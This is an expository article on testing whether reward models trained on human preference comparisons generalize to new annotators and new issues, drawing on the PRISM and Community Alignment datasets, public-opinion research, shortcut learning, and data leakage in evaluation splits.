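# Testing whether learned human preferences generalize to unseen populations and unseen issues

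## Reward models, annotators and held-out data

Developers of AI chatbots ask people to read two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A reward model is trained on these choices to give each answer a score meant to predict how much people prefer it. No developer can ask everyone about everything, so the scores also have to work for people who never took part and issues nobody asked about. To test whether they do, researchers withhold part of the data during training and check the model's predictions against it. Withholding random comparisons is a much easier test than withholding every choice made by a particular person, by everyone in a country, or on an issue such as drug policy.

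### From choices to scores

An annotator is a person whose choices or ratings serve as data. The basic record is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and the annotator's choice between them. Other formats can be converted to pairs. An annotator who picks the best of four responses supplies three pairs, one for the winner against each of the others, but doesn't rank the other three. An annotator who rates all four on a scale supplies up to six pairs.

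Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. In the common design, which Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe, a final layer turns the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. The link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats as standard. If response $a$ has score $r_a$ and response $b$ has score $r_b$, the probability that a person chooses $a$ is the logistic function of the difference:

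$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Suppose a user asks whether the state should legalize cannabis, and the model scores one response at 1.2 and another at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that an annotator picks the first. If the annotator does, the training loss for this pair is the negative logarithm of 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the second, which had a probability of 0.31, the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs, and an unexpected choice has a larger effect on the scores than an expected one. In this example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.69 for the unexpected choice and 0.31 for the expected one. A score is meaningful only relative to the other response's score, because the probability depends only on the difference between them.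 Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability.

The logistic shape follows from an assumption about how people choose. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives a derivation in which each annotator has a hidden utility for each response, random noise shifts both utilities at the moment of choice, and the annotator picks the response with the higher result. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this gives the formula above. More noise makes choices less sensitive to the scores. Doubling the noise scale in the cannabis example lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.60.

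The derivation gives each annotator their own utility, but ordinary training pools everyone's choices and fits one scoring function to them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to postulating a single user with the population's average preference. Pooling loses information about how annotators differ. A probability of 0.69 may mean that everyone leans mildly toward the first response, or that 69% of people firmly want it and 31% firmly want the other, and the pooled model gives the same pair of scores in both cases.

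Developers use the scores mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses that score well. Developers can also have a finished system write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, the reward model replaces human judgment on large numbers of responses that no human checks. If it has picked up a shortcut during its own training, such as favoring length, the language model trained on its scores will learn to write long responses.

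### Pair accuracy and the noise ceiling

A reward model's accuracy on its training data is a poor guide to how well it generalizes, because the model can memorize. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset, so that each preference pair was included in 20 training runs and left out of five. For the vast majority of pairs, the model ranked the pair correctly more often when it had trained on it.

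The usual measure on held-out data is pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Razin and colleagues count tied scores as half correct, while *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, counts them as errors. Pair accuracy ignores how much higher the chosen response scores.

Models usually can't reach perfect accuracy because people disagree with each other and with themselves. The best score any model could reach given this disagreement is called the noise ceiling. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A model that gives everyone the same scores can be right at most 51% of the time on that pair, even if its estimate of public opinion is exact.

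The highest accuracy a reward model can reach depends on whether it can tell people apart. If half the population picks response $a$ nine times out of ten and the other half picks $b$ nine times out of ten, no model can beat 50% without knowing who is choosing. A model that has this information can reach 90%, and the remaining 10% is people's own inconsistency. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between these two levels as the room for personalization, and it varies a great deal between datasets. Among the five most active annotators in a dataset of human-judged summaries of Reddit posts, the majority's choice matched the individual's 81% to 87% of the time, so a model that reproduced the majority's choice would do well. In a second dataset, with eight simulated users, the match ranged from 33% to 93%. The simulated users never contradict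 themselves, so a model that can tell them apart could reach 100%. For real people, the paper suggests that consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, but this figure comes from reliability norms for questionnaires and was not measured.

Psychologists face the same limit. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), models ranked how alike faces look. Each model made one prediction for participants who differed, so the paper reports upper and lower bounds on the ceiling, the score an ideal model could get. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) states that a typical human rater also falls short of the ceiling when the target is the average rating across people. Matching a typical human rater is then a lower standard than reaching the ceiling. A pair accuracy of 65% would be close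 to the best possible if the ceiling were 70%, but weak if it were 95%.

### The person-by-issue grid

Preference data can be arranged in a table with people as rows and issues as columns. An issue is a matter on which people take sides, and it can come up in many questions. Each cell holds one person's choices on one issue. A split is the rule for dividing the data between training and testing. The held-out unit is the kind of thing that is kept entirely out of training, whether a comparison, an annotator, a group, a country or an issue.

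Suppose the training data contain choices by Ana and many others on drug policy and taxation, but none by Ben and none by anyone on euthanasia. Four kinds of test are then possible.

| | Known issue | New issue |
|---|---|---|
| Known person | Ana, on a fresh pair about drug policy | Ana, on euthanasia |
| New person | Ben, on drug policy | Ben, on euthanasia |

To predict Ana's choices on drug policy, the model can use her earlier choices on that issue. For Ben, it can use other people's choices on drug policy, and if most people agree, a model that has learned only the majority position will score well. Predicting Ana's choices on euthanasia requires some connection between that issue and the ones she has already answered on. For Ben on euthanasia, the model has neither his past choices nor anyone else's choices on the issue. Holding out a demographic group or a country removes many rows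 at once.

Barreto and colleagues formally distinguish intra-user generalization, which is prediction for people who supplied training data, from inter-user generalization, which is prediction for anyone in the population. Both definitions assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so neither covers generalization to unseen issues. They also prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. The bound shrinks toward zero as annotators are added, but part of it remains if a fixed set of annotators only supplies more choices. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is tightest with one choice per annotator. However, a dataset collected that way can't be used to test a known person on a new issue, because that requires at least two choices from the same person.

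Researchers also differ in what they let the model see about a "new person" before the test. In the strict version, the model sees none of the person's answers, though it may get a description such as age or country. In few-shot adaptation, the researcher fits the trained model to the new person using a small number of their answers, then tests it on the rest.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents one way to adapt a reward model to new users. The model learns several scoring functions that all users share, and each user has a set of weights that combines them into a personal score. For a new user, only the weights change. Suppose there are two functions, one of which scores response $a$ 2 points above $b$, while the other scores it 1 point below. With equal weights, the difference is 0.5 and the predicted chance of choosing $a$ is 0.62. If a few answers from the user shift the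 weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the difference becomes −0.4 and the chance falls to 0.40, so the model now predicts that the user will choose $b$.

Studies that adapt a model to new users from a few answers differ in how many answers they use. Dong and colleagues test adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 pairs per new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides users into equal "seen" and "unseen" halves, then reserves part of the unseen users' data for adaptation, so "unseen" means only that these users were absent when the shared part of the model was trained. Such results measure how quickly a model learns a new user's preferences, but not how well it predicts the preferences of someone who has given no answers. If the adaptation and test answers concern the same issue, the results don't measure generalization to unseen issues either.

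### Models trained on surveys

Opinion surveys offer far more data on contested issues than chatbot comparisons do, but models trained on them usually predict how a group's answers divide among the options, so the rows of the grid become groups. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a US survey run by the Pew Research Center. The model receives a question and a description of a group, such as people living in the South, and returns a probability for each answer option, which is trained to match the share of the group that gave that answer. For a held-out group, the model gets the description but none of the group's answers.

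If a question splits a group 51 to 49, a prediction of 51 and 49 is perfect here, though it doesn't show which members hold which view.

Scoring such predictions requires a measure of distance between two distributions. Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counted as the share of answers moved times how far they move along the scale. If everyone in a group answers "somewhat likely" on a four-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely", a model that puts everyone at "very likely" is one step off, and one that puts everyone at "very unlikely" is two steps off. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the two discrepancies. It is zero when the distributions match and largest when they share no answers. It does not depend on the order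 of the options, so both models in the example would get the maximum value. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), which deals with whole countries, reports both Wasserstein distance, where lower is better, and one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where higher is better.

Suh and colleagues give two reference points for judging Wasserstein distances on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions on contentious social topics. Spreading the prediction evenly over all options gives a distance of 0.178. Comparing the human respondents with a random sample of themselves gives 0.031, which serves as a noise floor because it reflects only sampling variation. Several language models that they prompted without further training did worse than the even spread, so the 0.178 they call an upper bound is only a benchmark.

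### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence on generalization to new people comes from two datasets of chatbot comparisons, because both link each choice to the person who made it.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of responses judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
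| Prompts judged by ten or more people | none | 2,582 |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants first filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. They also rated how much various qualities in a chatbot mattered to them and described their own values in a few sentences. Each participant then had six conversations: two on anything, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. The opening message received up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models, and the participant rated each on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The UK and US samples were matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with some remaining skew, and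 the dataset as a whole leans White, Western and educated. Verhoeven and colleagues extract about 57,900 preference pairs from it, covering 1,396 people.

The Community Alignment dataset comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a project by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, led by Meta. They noticed that annotators often choose among responses that express much the same values, so an annotator's choice reveals little about that person. To address this, they prompted a single language model to write four responses representing diverse values, and annotators picked the best one. The annotators live in India (1,192), Brazil (703), the United States (672), Italy (531) and France (505), and the dataset records their age, gender, ethnicity, education and political orientation. The Indian sample is 69% male, and about three quarters are under 35. A subset of 2,215 people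 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but not on education. Papers use different parts of the dataset. Verhoeven and colleagues, for example, used the balanced English-language portion of an earlier release, with about 770 people and 137,000 pairs.

Neither dataset covers people and issues evenly. PRISM's participants chose their own subjects, so each person covers only a few issues, and no two people judged the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues later sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, but 30% of the messages fit none of them. Community Alignment has prompts that many people judged, but the instructions for generating its ready-made prompts excluded politics, hate speech and human rights. The issues it covers best are therefore everyday ones such as travel plans and writing help, and political disputes could appear only in prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

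## Underlying values and surface correlations

A reward model can pass the same test of predicting people's choices whether it has learned their underlying values or only surface correlations. An underlying value is a consideration, such as concern for personal liberty, that produces a person's choices across many issues. A surface correlation is a link in the data between preferred responses and a feature, such as length, that is not the reason people prefer them.

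### Values, opinions and norms

*A Unified Theory of Value-Based Reasoning and U.S. Public Opinion* (Goren, Schoen and colleagues, 2016) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition of a value. A value is an abstract belief about which goals or conduct are desirable. It applies across situations, guides how a person judges and acts, and ranks above or below the person's other values.

A preference is much narrower than a value because it concerns particular options, such as Ana picking response $a$ over response $b$. An opinion is a position on one issue, such as Ana's view that cannabis should be legal. Concern for liberty could produce both the preference and the opinion, but so could a belief that prohibition costs too much. The European Social Survey (2023) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by their breadth. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics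 and among friends, while attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations.

Social norms also depend on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines them as a group's rules about what its members may, must or must not do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* summarizes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow such a rule if they have certain expectations about others. If Ana supports legal cannabis only because her friends do and expect her to, her choices will change when she changes friends, but they shouldn't if she supports it out of concern for liberty.

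The ranking matters because most people care about both liberty and safety, but differ over which should take priority when they conflict. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) build this into a formal definition of value measurement as assigning a weight to each value on a list, based on a record of what a person has said and done. Barreto and colleagues' proposed reward model has a similar structure, with personal weights on shared features, as in *LoRe*. But their training procedure finds whatever features help to predict choices, which could include response length.

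A workable criterion is that a model has learned a value if its predictions follow the value when the accompanying features change. A researcher can apply this criterion without knowing how the model works inside, because it concerns only the predictions. A model can also meet it partially. For example, its predictions might follow liberty when length changes but not when tone changes.

Some surface correlations are less trivial than length. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) distinguishes knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. Converse expected that most Americans of his day had picked up the idea that communists are atheists, but that few could explain the connection. Such pairings can also change over time. The American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town right by the 1960s, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies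 on the urban left. A model trained on opinions from one period could predict well from these pairings and fail once the alliances shifted.

### A liberty model and a shortness model

Suppose every annotator in a dataset prefers the response that better respects personal liberty, but picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time. Suppose also that in 90% of the training pairs, the response that better respects liberty is shorter. On drug policy, for instance, responses supporting legalization might be two sentences long and those supporting prohibition six.

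A liberty model, which gives higher scores to responses that respect liberty, ranks 90% of the pairs correctly. No model can do better, because the remaining 10% are random errors. A shortness model, which gives higher scores to shorter responses, gets 82%. It is right when the liberty response is shorter and the annotator picks it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and also when the liberty response is longer and the annotator makes a mistake (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If $q$ is the share of pairs in which the liberty response is shorter, the shortness model's accuracy is

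$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

If new annotators with the same values judge the same issues, $q$ stays at 0.9 and neither score changes. On a new issue where length and liberty are unrelated, $q$ is 0.5, so the liberty model still scores 90% but the shortness model falls to 50%. If the liberty response were usually the longer one, with $q$ at 0.1, the shortness model would score 18%, far worse than guessing.

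A third model memorizes the majority view on each issue, such as support for legal cannabis and lower taxes, without representing what connects these views. If the liberty response always takes the majority's side on the training issues, this model scores 90% on those issues, as the liberty model does. Its accuracy doesn't drop with new annotators, because they hold the same views. It has no stored view on euthanasia, so it performs at chance there.

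| | Random held-out pairs | New annotators, same issues | New issue, length unrelated to liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shortness model | 82% | 82% | 50% |
| Majority-view model | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Training may favor the shortness model, even though the liberty model fits the data better, if length is easier to recognize than respect for liberty. Any language model can detect length, but judging which of two responses better respects liberty takes some understanding. Suppose the model judges this correctly only 80% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with length. Relying on this judgment alone gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, against 82% for length. Combining the two cues doesn't raise the accuracy, because length is the better guide to liberty when they conflict. Length is right 90% of the time, and the model's judgment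 80%. Following length every time is therefore the most accurate strategy on the training data. On the new issue, that strategy gets 50%, while the imperfect judgment of liberty would get 74%.

### From held-out accuracy to values

The inference "it predicts held-out choices, so it learned the values" needs four premises:

1. The model's accuracy on the held-out choices is close to the best any model could reach.
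2. A model that relied on surface features or memorized positions would have scored clearly worse on those choices.
3. The people in the test have values that produce their choices on these issues.
4. Nothing else that connects issues, such as party loyalty, would give the same predictions.

In the example, comparing scores with the ceiling rules out the shortness model, but only because the error rate is known to be 10%. With real annotators, a researcher who hasn't measured how consistently people choose can't tell whether a score of 82% comes from a good model of inconsistent people or from a model that learned a shortcut. Even when the error rate is known, the comparison can't rule out the majority-view model, because that model reaches the ceiling.

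A model trained on surveys can predict a group's answers to each question almost as accurately as possible and still miss which answers go together in the same person, which is what a value is supposed to explain. Suppose half of a group supports legal cannabis and half supports legal euthanasia. They could be the same half, which would fit a shared concern for liberty, or opposite halves. A model that predicts 50% for each question is perfect in both cases. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured this gap on the values questionnaire of the European Social Survey. They trained one language model on separate questions and built a second system that also learned from complete questionnaires which answers occur in the same person. The second system was designed to match the first model's answer rates for each question, so both had the same Jensen-Shannon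 divergence from the real answers, 0.024 on questions about values absent from training. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which rises when people's answers to related questions vary together. Compared with its value among real respondents, the first model was off by 0.363 on average and the second system by 0.078.

Whether a surface model would have scored worse depends on the split. Random held-out pairs and new annotators leave both the issues and the link between length and liberty as they were in training, so the shortness model still scores 82% and the majority-view model 90%. The majority-view model always fails on a new issue, but the shortness model fails only if the link between length and liberty does not hold there. If one language model wrote all the responses and argued for liberty briefly on every issue, the shortness model would score 82% on euthanasia too. Researchers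 have measured shortcuts of this kind in real reward models, so a new-issue test is stronger evidence when researchers report how such features correlate with people's choices on the new issue. They can also change the length of a response directly and see whether its score changes.

### Do attitudes cohere across issues?

The inference also assumes that people have values that link one issue to another. Political scientists have argued about this for sixty years, mostly using surveys of American voters.

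Converse called the connections within a person's beliefs "constraint." In the static sense, constraint is how well one known attitude predicts a person's other attitudes, which is close to what a test on a new issue measures. He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of voters on seven questions. Positions on different domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among candidates and 0.23 among voters, on a scale where 0 means none. Between domestic and foreign issues, the averages were 0.25 and 0.11. Sometimes the direction also differed. Candidates who favored federal aid to schools were likely to favor an active foreign policy too, while voters who favored the aid were slightly less likely to do so than other voters.

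Voters also changed their answers between interviews about two years apart. Only about 65% were on the same side of a typical issue both times, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Converse found that the pattern fitted a population in which some people hold a fixed view and the rest answer at random. If the random answers divide evenly, the 65% figure implies that 30% of people hold a fixed view. No model could then predict people's next answers on that issue with more than about 65% accuracy, even given their previous ones.

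Converse also cites a finding by James Prothro and Charles Grigg that bears directly on the liberty example. Americans widely supported general principles of freedom and tolerance, but their support faded quickly when they were asked about specific cases. Converse thought they held both opinions sincerely and didn't see that the case fell under the principle. A reward model that applied the principle consistently would mispredict their answers about such cases.

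The main reply to Converse is that surveys measure opinions badly. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions could make stable opinions look unstable, and later work found that averaging several questions on a topic gives much steadier results. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, also argue that accounts of an unstable and incoherent public are overstated. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, tested the measurement explanation with four economic questions that the same Americans answered in 1972 and 1976. Averaging all four raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. But the correlation for averaged answers was 0.88 among people who could correctly say which presidential candidate stood further left on all four questions, and 0.36 among those who could do so on none.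 If bad questions were the main problem, the second group's averaged answers should have been steadier. Freeder, Lenz and Turney estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Swatton (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Survey Response*, similarly writes that most survey answers are made up on the spot.

Unstable opinions and unconnected opinions are different problems for a reward model. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, separated them using 13 policy questions that 1,137 Americans answered in January 2014, 513 of whom answered again in late February. Their model treats person $i$'s answer on issue $j$ at time $t$ as the sum of three parts:

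$$Y^*_{ijt} = \beta_j\theta_i + \nu_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's position on a single ideological scale and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that scale bears on the issue. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is a stable opinion on the issue that can't be predicted from the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is whatever changes from one interview to the next. Ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, stable issue-specific opinions for 42%, and instability for 45% (shares are rounded). Allowing a second ideological scale raised ideology's share to 24%. Views on marijuana were among the most stable and were almost impossible to predict from a person's other positions.

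These shares imply rough limits on accuracy. If a question divides people evenly into two sides and all three parts follow normal distributions, a predictor that captures a share $s$ of the variation picks the right side with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

A model given a person's stable position on an issue captures 55% of the variation and is right about 77% of the time. A model given only the person's ideology, which is all it would have on a new issue, is right about 62% of the time when ideology is measured on one scale and 66% with two. If accuracy falls from 77% to the mid-60s on a new issue, the reason could therefore be that people's views don't follow closely from their ideology, rather than a flaw in the model. These figures are for policy questions in one survey, and nobody has done the same decomposition for comparisons of chatbot responses. The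 62% and 66% figures may also be too low, because any value that the scales don't capture counts as idiosyncrasy.

*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2026), a book based on British surveys that followed the same people over time, argues that such opinions deserve more attention. According to the book, many citizens have meaningful opinions on particular issues but combine them in ways no ideology would predict. That would make a liberty model less accurate. Suppose half the annotators favor liberty on euthanasia as they do on drug policy, while the other half base their views on euthanasia on something unrelated to liberty. The liberty model gets 90% on the first half and 50% on the second, so its overall score falls 20 points to 70% even though it tracks liberty perfectly.

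Goren and colleagues also found evidence for values that span issues. In two US surveys, from 2011 and 2012, two groups of Schwartz's basic values predicted opinions on economic, racial and cultural issues, civil liberties and foreign policy. One group was concern for the welfare of others, and the other was attachment to tradition, conformity and security. Openness to change, which includes independence of thought and action, was only a modest predictor. This is the group closest to personal liberty, so the annotators in the example may be less typical than they look.

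Ye and colleagues looked for consistency in what people write. They used a language model to extract value-laden statements from 791 blogs and found that 86.6% of the readings agreed with the blogger's overall score on the value concerned. This figure overstates the consistency because the overall score is an average of the same readings.

The evidence suggests that values link issues but account for a modest part of most people's opinions. They account for more among people who follow politics closely. Lauderdale and colleagues estimate the share due to ideology at 23% among respondents with high political knowledge, 12% among other respondents, and 55% among state legislators. A test on new issues should therefore be easier to pass when the annotators are politically engaged, regardless of what the model has learned.

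### Other links between issues

A person's opinions may be connected by party loyalty rather than by an underlying value. *Party identification and core political values* (2005) found that Americans' party loyalties were more stable than their commitments to equal opportunity, limited government, traditional family values and moral tolerance. Party loyalty influenced three of these four values, but the values didn't influence party loyalty. A model that inferred each annotator's party could predict their choices on a new issue if it also had data on the parties' positions. Its predictions would fail on an issue the parties hadn't taken up, or after one of them changed its position.

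Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, tested whether changing one opinion changes related ones. They randomly assigned people to read one of four newspaper opinion pieces, or none. Each piece argued for a libertarian position on a different issue (transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' healthcare or Wall Street), and all four criticized government waste and interference. If readers connected these issues through a general view of government, a piece about one should have affected their opinions on the others.

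Changing people's opinions on one subject didn't detectably change their opinions on the others. Across samples of about 3,000 and 2,500 ordinary respondents and 2,200 congressional staff, journalists and other professionals, the articles moved opinions on their own subject by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations. The average effect on the other subjects was 1.4% as large, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. This was true even among the professionals, whose opinions on the four subjects correlated at 0.22 on average. Coppock and Green suggest that people in politics may face criticism for inconsistent positions, which could make their opinions correlate without one causing another.

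Values may still affect opinions despite this result. An article about railway subsidies may change what a reader believes about railways without changing the reader's concern for liberty. Coppock and Green acknowledge that their results fit a model in which a belief system shapes both opinions and the article changes one of them without changing the belief system. The experiment does show that a correlation between opinions on different issues doesn't establish why they correlate, and a reward model's success on a new issue may depend only on such a correlation.

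### Is accurate prediction enough?

One could reject the distinction between underlying values and surface correlations and say that a reward model only has to predict preferences. Barreto and colleagues define success this way, without mentioning values, as low expected error over people, prompts and responses from a given distribution.

There is a good case for this view. If a reward model ranks responses as people would, how it does so doesn't change what users get. Researchers can't observe values directly and infer them from what people say and do. A value could therefore be regarded as a compact summary of choices, and a model that predicts the choices has everything the summary contains. Asking people for their reasons may not help, because, as Barreto and colleagues note, people often can't fully articulate them. If most stable opinions are specific to single issues, a model that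 derived everything from a few values would also do worse than one that stored what people think about each issue. On drug policy, the majority-view model is no worse than the liberty model, and it would be the better model if people's views on drugs had little to do with liberty.

Most of this is right, but it depends on the reward model being accurate on the responses it will have to score, and using a reward model changes those responses. A language model trained on the shortness model's scores will write short responses whether or not they respect liberty, which breaks the correlation that gave the shortness model its 82%. New issues break other correlations, because users ask about matters that no annotator judged. Someone who cares only about prediction still needs the reward model to predict accurately after these changes. For annotators who choose on the basis of liberty, this means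 its scores must follow liberty even when the accompanying features change.

The two views differ only where people's choices don't stem from values, or where the accompanying features never change. In the first case there is no value to learn, and a model should be judged against how predictable people are. In the second, the shortness model's only practical fault is that it scores 8 points lower than the liberty model. Even in these cases, accuracy on familiar issues can't replace testing on new ones. The majority-view model scores 90% on drug policy and taxation, the highest score the noise allows, but it would do no better than chance on euthanasia.

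## Random splits and what they leave shared

Most tests of reward models use a random split. The researcher shuffles all the preference pairs, trains on perhaps 90% of them and tests on the rest, so the held-out unit is a single comparison. This removes a few choices from cells across the person-by-issue grid but rarely empties a cell. The model is therefore tested on some of Ana's choices on drug policy after training on her other choices on that issue.

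### What training and test data have in common

A random split of comparisons puts the same annotators in both the training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per annotator in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. With 10% withheld, the model trains on about 60 and 17 of a typical annotator's comparisons. Some datasets can't be split by annotator. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the choices, but it doesn't record who made which choice.

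Random splits also leave prompts shared between the training and test sets. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If one of ten judgments of the same prompt lands in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is about one in a billion.

In a random split, the same AI models wrote the training and test responses. PRISM used 21 models and Community Alignment used one, a version of Meta's Llama. In Community Alignment, the first four responses in each conversation are one default answer and three that Llama wrote to represent diverse values. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues that also offered one default answer among four, Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. If Community Alignment's annotators also picked it 61% of the time, a reward model that always preferred the default and guessed on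 all other pairs would reach a pair accuracy of 74% on these first responses without representing any value. A random split would not reveal this, because the default answers in the test set have the same style as those in the training set.

Annotators also worked from the same instructions, which told them to rely on their own opinions and to talk to the model about something important to them. Zhang and colleagues took the second instruction from PRISM, so even a test across the two datasets would not remove its influence. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks and found that crowdworkers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, which led to overestimates of model performance. Those crowdworkers wrote the test items. In preference datasets, annotators write many of the prompts but not the responses,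 so instructions probably influence which subjects come up more than which responses annotators prefer.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues collected their data in two recruitment waves, in April and May 2025 and in September and October, and a random split puts people from both waves on both sides.

Accuracy on a test set therefore can't expose a shortcut based on a pattern that the test set shares with the training data. As the shortness model showed, a shortcut fails once its feature is no longer correlated with the chosen response. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) states this formally for spurious features in general, including flattery. A random split never removes that correlation, because its test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

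*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looks for shortcuts that survive a random split. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a certain word. The researchers then divide the data at random and keep a pattern only if it is associated with a particular label in both parts. In a dataset of sentence pairs, the word "never" was associated with the label "contradiction". They also found such patterns in preference data. But finding a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. When the researchers edited ten patterns out of the sentence pairs, one classifier's predictions shifted as expected for nine of them and another's for six.

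A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can still find it with a random split by breaking down the results by the feature it relies on. The shortness model from the earlier example scores 82% on random held-out pairs overall, but 90% on pairs where the liberty response is shorter and 10% on pairs where it is longer. The liberty model scores 90% on both groups. This breakdown works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and only if the test set contains enough pairs in which the shortcut fails. Community Alignment has no pairs that could show how a reward model handles another chatbot's style.

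### Leakage

Leakage, where the training data reveal the answer to a particular test item, is a more direct problem. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents a case in Kirin's earlier work on HH-RLHF. Kirin trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal representations, to tell which of two responses a person had preferred. Each preference pair supplied two rows of data: the difference between the two responses' representations, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin then split the data by row, so many test rows were sign-reversed copies of training rows. Any probe of this type that classifies a row correctly also classifies its reversed copy correctly, and this one scored 84.5%. When Kirin kept both rows of each pair on the same side of the split, accuracy was 61.5%.

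Leakage can also lower a score. A second probe labeled single responses as chosen or rejected. For 74% of its test responses, the training data contained the other response in the pair, which came from the same conversation but had the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test response its partner's label, so it was right only 21.75% of the time, far below chance. When the split kept each pair together, it was right 54.9% of the time. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that have data on both sides of the split; the count should be zero.

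Splitting by pair can still leak test answers into the training set. Suppose a PRISM participant rates three responses at 80, 60 and 30, which gives three pairs. If 80 over 60 and 60 over 30 are in the training set and 80 over 30 is in the test set, a model that has learned the training pairs must get the test pair right, because its scores already put the three responses in order. Keeping all pairs from one set of ratings in the same split prevents this.

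Repeated prompts are a weaker form of leakage, since a different person may have judged different responses. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, which uses public preference data, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed 2,245 of 24,806 evaluation pairs (9%) because their prompts appeared elsewhere in the data. Only 121 of these overlapped with the training set. Memorizing all 121 would have added less than half a percentage point to a model's accuracy, compared with the 23 points in Kirin's case.

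Near-duplicates are harder to count because a search for identical text misses translations and rewordings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had 1,146 English prompts translated into the other languages of Community Alignment, including Italian. Verhoeven and colleagues report that scores on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, fell markedly after its makers removed prompts similar to those in common training data.

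### What do reward models memorize?

Verhoeven and colleagues went further than a random split by withholding all of a person's data together, and their results show how much the training and held-out data still share. They trained reward models on PRISM and on part of Community Alignment, with 25 runs per dataset, and included each preference pair in 20 of those runs.

This design let them measure counterfactual memorization, which is how much better a model does on a pair because it trained on that pair:

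$$\text{CM} = E[p \mid \text{pair in training}] - E[p \mid \text{pair not in training}]$$

Here $p$ is the probability the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. If $p$ averages 0.9 over the 20 models that saw a pair and 0.6 over the five that didn't, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.3. A value near zero is ambiguous because the models may be right in both cases or wrong in both, so the researchers also analyzed the two averages separately.

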